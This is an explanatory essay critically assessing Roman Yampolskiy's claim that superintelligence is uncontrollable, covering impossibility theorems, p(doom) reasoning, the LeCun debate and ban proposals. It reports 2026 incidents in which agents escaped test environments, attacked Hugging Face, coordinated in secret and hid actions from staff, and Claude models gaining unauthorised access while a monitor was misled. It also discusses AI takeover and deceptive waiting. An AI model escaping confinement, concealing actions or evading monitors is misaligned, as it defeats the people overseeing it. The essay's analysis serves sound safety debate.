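Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting system can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking and always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to satisfy all human values at once, but an AI that merely leaves people alive and free to govern themselves does not need a perfect ranking of everything they care about. Similarly, a theorem on fairness shows that a predictor usually cannot meet three plausible standards of fair treatment at once, but an AI can be unfair and still be under control.

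Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can work out what a person wants from their behaviour without making further assumptions. Somebody who walks past a gym every day may dislike exercise, or may want to exercise but lack the willpower. A car under aligned control has to tell these cases apart. Its designers can build in assumptions about how people fail to act on their wishes, but they cannot tell from behaviour whether those assumptions are right.

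One of Yampolskiy's arguments relies on an estimate instead of a claim of impossibility. Critics object that Rice's theorem, the limit on checking arbitrary programs, does not matter because designers could choose a program they can check. He replied in 2020 that they probably wouldn't. A leading AI conference drew more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100, so he put the share of safety researchers at about 1%. He calculated that even if they were ten times as productive as others, the first AGI would have at most a 9% chance of being designed for safety from the start. He treats safety researchers as a rival team, but many of them work on the same systems as everyone else. His estimate is also a forecast of behaviour that people could change.

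### What the survey counts as proved

Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty results and sort them by what makes the task impossible.

| Mechanism | The obstacle | Proved | Not fully proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Formal reasoning cannot settle every question, especially about itself | A consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness | People cannot switch off an advanced AI |
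| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone does not reveal preferences | None listed |
| Induction | Many theories fit the same limited experience | Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other | No set of rules can capture morality |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties exclude one another | Arrow's theorem | Two accidental copies of a selfish AI cannot perfectly control each other |
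| Intractability | The answer takes too much time or memory | Building up ethics from individual cases takes too much computation | Some mathematical proofs are too long for people to survey |

Most of the results that Brcic and Yampolskiy grade as proved are general theorems of mathematics, economics or computer science. The claims about superintelligence itself tend to have lower grades. They conclude that the deductive results rule out a 100% guarantee of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They leave open how high a probability would be enough.

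### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy criticizes AI safety researchers for assuming that the control problem has a solution. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend money on it. He puts the burden of proof on those who believe AI can be controlled, and says that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible could definitively refute him.

Researchers do not always work in that order. Mathematicians have tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis without first showing that a proof exists. Yudkowsky warned that a single counterexample defeats a claim of impossibility, which also puts the burden of proof on Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky added that such a claim covers every possible mind, including those of humans, "some of whom are nice".

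Yampolskiy also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the lack of a solution so far is little evidence that alignment is impossible. Christiano says that researchers usually either solve a cleanly stated algorithmic problem or prove it impossible within ten years, and that early failures reveal little about which will happen. Even if the clean versions of alignment turned out to be impossible, a messier solution made up of many easier tasks might still exist. Christiano thinks that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

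The burden of proof depends on the claim. If Yampolskiy wants to call the impossibility of control a theorem, he has to prove it, and the absence of a working method is not a proof. But a company that wants to build a superintelligence has to show that it is safe enough, and the lack of proof that it is unsafe is not enough. His demand for evidence is therefore much more convincing as an objection to building a superintelligence than as support for his proof.

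### Aguirre's slow CEO

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre reached a similar conclusion without relying on a paradox. He directs the Future of Life Institute, which partly funded Yampolskiy's paper. In the institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025*, he said he was "more convinced than ever" that a superintelligence would not be under human control.

Aguirre defines meaningful control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It does not require the system to obey every order. He gives three reasons why people would lose these abilities. First, control puts them in conflict with an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Second, even a well-meaning superintelligence would think too fast and too deeply for people to supervise it meaningfully. Third, competing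 companies have strong reasons to hand decisions over to AI and neglect safeguards.

He compares people to a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. In what feels to her like a week, her staff do almost a year of work. They could wait for her approval, but then they would lose to competitors that did not wait.

Much of this depends on circumstances that could change. Governments could slow the race, for example, and Aguirre allows that developers might reach a controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually and with extreme care. To do so, they would have to reverse current practice almost completely. Yampolskiy, by contrast, says that no controllable design exists. Aguirre's claim is weaker and easier to defend, because he only has to show that developers are likely to lose control on their present course.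 Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, wrote that the paper points to some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

### A universe for each person

Even a superintelligence that wanted to serve humanity would have to deal with people who want incompatible things. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposed that each person live in a simulated universe that adapts to her values, so nobody would have to compromise. She could be a king or a slave, face dangers if she enjoyed them, and undo actions she regretted. The other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness. Two people could also share a universe, but each would get less of what she wants, and they would have the option to "divorce".

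The proposal addresses only how to merge different people's values. Yampolskiy assumes that we already know how to learn each person's values accurately and build them into an AI, which is most of the alignment problem. His proposal also requires a superintelligence to run the physical world and divide its resources among the simulations. If that system failed, everyone's universe would fail with it. His claim that a failure would endanger only a simulation and its virtual inhabitants is therefore true only of an AI that runs a single universe.

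Some wishes would also still conflict. A man who wants to live with his actual wife would not be satisfied with a copy of her, and she might want to live elsewhere. Yampolskiy admits that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other people's universes. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the idea a conceptual tool, "if not practical".

### Can anybody own an AI that nobody controls?

In *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that nobody can legally own an advanced AI, because owning something intangible requires the ability to control it, and nobody can control one. He takes it as established that all types of control are impossible, which goes further than his survey with Brcic.

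He also gives reasons that do not depend on this premise. Thieves can copy a model by studying its answers, and existing methods of proving ownership, such as hidden watermarks, have weaknesses. An AI that keeps rewriting itself might change so much that its owner could not identify it after a theft. If courts ever recognised an AI as a person, owning it would be a form of slavery.

The premise is doubtful because the law often assigns ownership to people who lack complete control. A farmer still owns a bull that has broken through a fence, and may have to pay for the damage. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that run without human direction. If nobody can trace such a system to its creator, the law could assign it to whoever owns the server it runs on, or to the first person who gains access to it and takes custody. The government could pay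 a bounty to anyone who takes charge of a harmful system.

Here ownership is a way to get somebody to take control, whereas Yampolskiy treats control as a condition of ownership. His version could also defeat his aim of holding developers responsible, because a company might escape liability by building something it could not control. A court could prevent this by naming the company as owner and making it pay for the damage, but the ruling would not help the company stop a superintelligence.

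## How does he get from loss of control to a 99.9% chance of extinction?

In 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. People in the field call such an estimate a "p(doom)". Fridman had introduced him as someone whose p(doom) was 99.99% with "many more nines", compared with 1% to 20% for the engineers who build AI. News reports of the interview gave Yampolskiy's figure as 99.9%. But Yampolskiy replied with an argument and didn't give a number, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*.

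### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy told Fridman that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said developers might do a good job with the next few models, but the models will keep improving, interact with malicious people, and eventually modify themselves. He repeated that humanity, unlike the victim of an ordinary hack, gets only one chance. He said Fridman was therefore asking how likely people are to write the most complex software ever without any bugs on the first try, and then keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

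He doesn't expect safety research to catch up. He argues that developers get a better model when they use ten times the computing power, but that giving a safety organisation ten times the money doesn't produce ten times the safety.

Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is too strong. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, a law that physicists have tested extensively. No comparable law forbids a safe superintelligence, and his proof of uncontrollability rules out only perfect control. Safety also doesn't require bug-free software. Airliners fly every day on imperfect software because most bugs are harmless and pilots or backup systems can deal with many of the others.

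Yampolskiy also argued that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years is bound to go wrong at some point. That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If every error were fatal, keeping the risk for the century below 1% would require an error rate of no more than about three per 10²¹ decisions. No engineer could promise that, but hardly any system is so fragile that every error is fatal. His argument is stronger if the AI is trying to escape control, because it would then search for flaws deliberately and need only one it could exploit. This assumes that the AI wants to escape, which cannot be inferred from the number of bugs.

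### How high would the yearly risk have to be?

In September 2026, Nate Hagens asked Yampolskiy on The Great Simplification whether he had changed his odds. Yampolskiy answered that the 99.9% figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared it to asking people for their odds of building a perpetual motion device, which they would put at zero. He said the individual nines have no connection to any property of a model. He also made the claim conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, so he was not predicting that humanity will die out whatever it does.

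It is still useful to ask what would make the figure true. The yearly risks in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Total risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| 6.7% every year | 99.9% |
| 1% every year | 63% |
| 0.1% every year | About 10% |
| 5% in the first year, then half as much each year | About 10% |

With a constant yearly risk of 6.7%, the chance of surviving a century is 0.933¹⁰⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the risk starts at 5% but halves every year, almost all of the danger is over within a decade. Yampolskiy's claim that disaster is only "a question of time" after people lose control therefore holds only if the risk does not shrink too quickly.

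Yampolskiy thinks the risk would not shrink over time, because the systems keep getting more capable and because a superintelligence might behave well for ten years while it gathers resources and makes backups, so quiet years would not show that people were safe. But an AI has little reason to wait once nobody can stop it. If it had run the world for fifty years without killing anyone, the most likely explanation would be that it did not want to. Much of the risk might therefore fall in the first years after a takeover.

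### Losing control and dying out

For AI to cause extinction, somebody must build a superintelligence, people must lose control of it, and it must kill everyone. If, for illustration, the first two steps each had a probability of 90% and the third 50%, the probability of extinction would be about 41%. Yampolskiy takes the first step as given and treats the second as certain, so the third step, which he argues for least, would need a probability of 99.9% to produce his estimate.

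In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy wrote that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that the superintelligence decides everything. He told Fridman that people might be kept alive like animals in a zoo, might lose their sense of purpose because machines did all the work, or might suffer so badly that they wished they were dead. In April 2026, an interviewer on Triggernometry suggested that an AI might look after humanity like a beloved pet. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), Yampolskiy replied that "it could happen" and called it one of the better outcomes, though owners sometimes have their pets neutered or put down.

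In the same interview, he gave some reasons why an AI might kill people. It might do so as a side effect, for example by freezing the planet so that its computers ran more efficiently. He admitted that such scenarios are "not grounded in anything" and meant them only to show that the AI need not care about us. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, but it could stop them by taking away their computers. He also told Fridman that whenever a more advanced civilisation visited a more primitive one, the result was genocide, "every single time". This is false. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, for example, and no genocide followed.

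The figure is also hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody can predict a superintelligence. When people ask how it would kill everyone, he answers that squirrels could not imagine how humans might kill them either. But if nobody can predict its goals, nobody can be 99.9% sure that they involve killing everyone. He could reply that a club player can foresee losing to a chess engine whose moves she cannot predict, but she knows that the engine's goal is to win. The 99.9% figure makes more sense as his confidence that people would lose control than as the probability that they would die.

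### Where Yann LeCun disagrees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, is one of Yampolskiy's best-known opponents. Fridman read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun wrote that people control the risks of AI because they build it and decide what it becomes. Yampolskiy answered that this was true of older programs, whose rules people wrote by hand. He said that today's developers supply data and computing power, let the model grow like an "alien plant", and then spend years finding out what it can do.

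LeCun had also written that open research and open-source software are the best ways to understand and reduce the risks. Yampolskiy agreed that this had worked for ordinary software, which many volunteers test and repair. But he thought releasing powerful agents openly would be like giving weapons to psychopaths.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the source of such disagreements. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from Fridman's interviews and break the reasoning behind each into premises. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated. The researchers then compared opposing arguments to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain if the two sides settled everything else. Two people checked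 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

LeCun and Yampolskiy gave separate interviews, so this comparison doesn't show how either would answer the other. Both consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure, which Yampolskiy says they could not. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks attacks by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead.

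Koçak and colleagues do not judge who is right. On speed, Yampolskiy reasonably worries that a model could become dangerous two months into a nine-month training run, before anyone tests the finished product. But speed matters less to him than to LeCun. When Fridman suggested that all this might take decades, Yampolskiy said he could "go with that", since he expects the same outcome either way.

Whether people could recover from the first serious failure is the harder question. Extinction is permanent, but that does not show that the first such failure would cause it. LeCun's defence requires enough AIs that are both strong and reliably on people's side, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee that. He argued in his 2020 paper that several AIs are harder to make safe than one. That is true if all of them have to be safe, but LeCun's defence requires only enough safe ones to stop the rest.

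### What happened in the 2026 incidents?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environments, got into the company's systems and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. On 1 September, Yampolskiy described this on The Great Simplification as "four months of thousands of agents working together" to escape and do what they had decided to do. He saw it as confirming his 2012 warning that an AI will escape any confinement.

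He exaggerated the scale of the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff traced its origins to 7 May, a little over two months before the agents entered Hugging Face. About 700 agents attacked the platform over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were also trying to get past a hacking test, so they were pursuing a version of their assigned task by unapproved means.

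Yampolskiy was right about the more disturbing part, that the agents worked together and some tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI acknowledged this in a report covered by Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Agents considered telling a human in only six of 1,300 transcripts, and none did so, according to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026). They also justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents for the good of the "collective". For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July from inside the company, so the public does not have to rely on OpenAI's word alone.

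Anthropic reported a different pattern in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents during security tests, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each model worked alone and stuck to its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their targets were real.

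Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too much on what they wrote. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as simulated too. This supports Yampolskiy's doubts about explaining AI and about relying on checkers that also need checking. In a simulated version of that case, however, the model from the incident took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. 30% is still alarming, but the drop suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour.

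None of these incidents came close to killing everyone, and people could investigate them afterwards, so they fit LeCun's view that failures are recoverable, at least for now. Yampolskiy would reply that an AI does damage in proportion to its abilities, so we can learn little about a superintelligence from weaker systems. That is a fair point, but it also makes the incidents poor evidence for his 99.9% estimate.

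Yampolskiy had told Fridman that accidents would work like vaccines, because people would see that they had survived a small one and carry on. The response in 2026 was mixed. He told Hagens that at least two laboratories had stopped some of their most advanced work for a couple of weeks and that the US government had banned a few models.

### His forecasts of AGI and unemployment

Yampolskiy told Fridman in 2024 that AGI might be two years away, though he said he did not know for sure and was relying on prediction markets and the heads of AI companies. In April 2026, he still thought it could be "a year or two" away, so his predicted date had moved back about as fast as time had passed. AI improved enormously in between, but Yampolskiy counts a system as AGI only if people can find no task that a human can do and the system cannot, including driving a car and playing the guitar.

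He defended the 2026 date by saying it came from "super forecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. That is harder than matching an average person, and the panel answered in April and May, before AI's biggest successes in mathematics. Still, superforecasters no longer offer much support for a date as early as his.

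In 2025, Yampolskiy said that AI could leave 99% of workers unemployed by 2030. He explained on Triggernometry that an AGI would be like a new employee who costs nothing and works around the clock, so companies could automate all computer work as soon as it arrived. Robots would take over physical work about three years later. A few jobs would survive because customers prefer a human.

So far, the effects are much smaller and fall mainly on the young. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but detected no drop in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (reported by Head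 Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

The forecast could still come true, since 2030 is years away and an AGI might change the labour market faster than today's models have. But Yampolskiy moves too quickly from what a machine can do to what employers will do with it. Companies have to reorganise their work, laws may require a human to take responsibility, and manufacturers have to build the robots.

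In his most recent forecast, he told Hagens that recursive self-improvement could start around 2027. He said he did not know how long the process would take to "fully blow up". The forecast will be hard to prove wrong because it is compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2028 or decades later.

### From a pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023, Yampolskiy signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A year later, he told Fridman that a pause should have no set length and should last until developers showed that they could explain a system, predict the steps it would take, control it and verify it. If he was right that they never could, the pause would become a permanent ban.

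By September 2026, he had dropped the condition. "A pause is not enough", he told Hagens, and nobody should ever create a general superintelligence. He would still allow narrow AI, even if it were superhuman at its one job. Developers would pick a problem such as protein folding and train a model only for that problem, instead of on all the data they can find. People would get new medicines, the companies would still get rich, and a human would decide when to use each tool.

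Yampolskiy says that not building something is easy, but each company fears that if it stops, the others will carry on. He therefore wants the United States and China to make all of them stop at once. He thinks both governments have a selfish reason to agree, because neither the Communist Party nor an American president would stay in power after somebody built a superintelligence. This works only if both governments believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, because a government that thinks it can control one will want to build it first.

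Enforcement is another problem. Yampolskiy himself told Fridman in 2024 that nobody could monitor training runs properly, and that once a desktop computer was powerful enough, "any kid in the garage" could train a model. He called much of the proposed regulation "security theater" but supported it anyway, because it would slow companies down and make them spend money on lawyers instead of computers. If computing keeps getting cheaper, a permanent ban will become harder to enforce every year. It could still delay advanced AI for a long time while training requires huge data centres, which are difficult to hide.

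The boundary of narrow AI is also unclear. A protein-folding model is clearly narrow, but a model that writes software can help build almost anything, including a more general AI. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quotes Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, who wrote that a policy of building only tools and not agents "doesn't look tenable". A ban would need a rule for the cases in between, such as a limit on training data or on what a system may do without human approval. Companies would have an incentive to build systems that only just comply with that rule.

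In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a movable limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on each limit and could pass it only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build a superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal resembles the conditional pause that Yampolskiy described in 2024, except that they expect developers to be able to meet the conditions.

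One proposal for limiting AI would measure its capability by how well it predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Yampolskiy would go further and object that safeguards that work at one level of capability may fail at the next, and if the next level is a superintelligence, people might find out too late. A movable limit therefore needs evidence about systems that nobody has built yet, while a permanent ban would give up the benefits of a superintelligence even if somebody found a way to control it.
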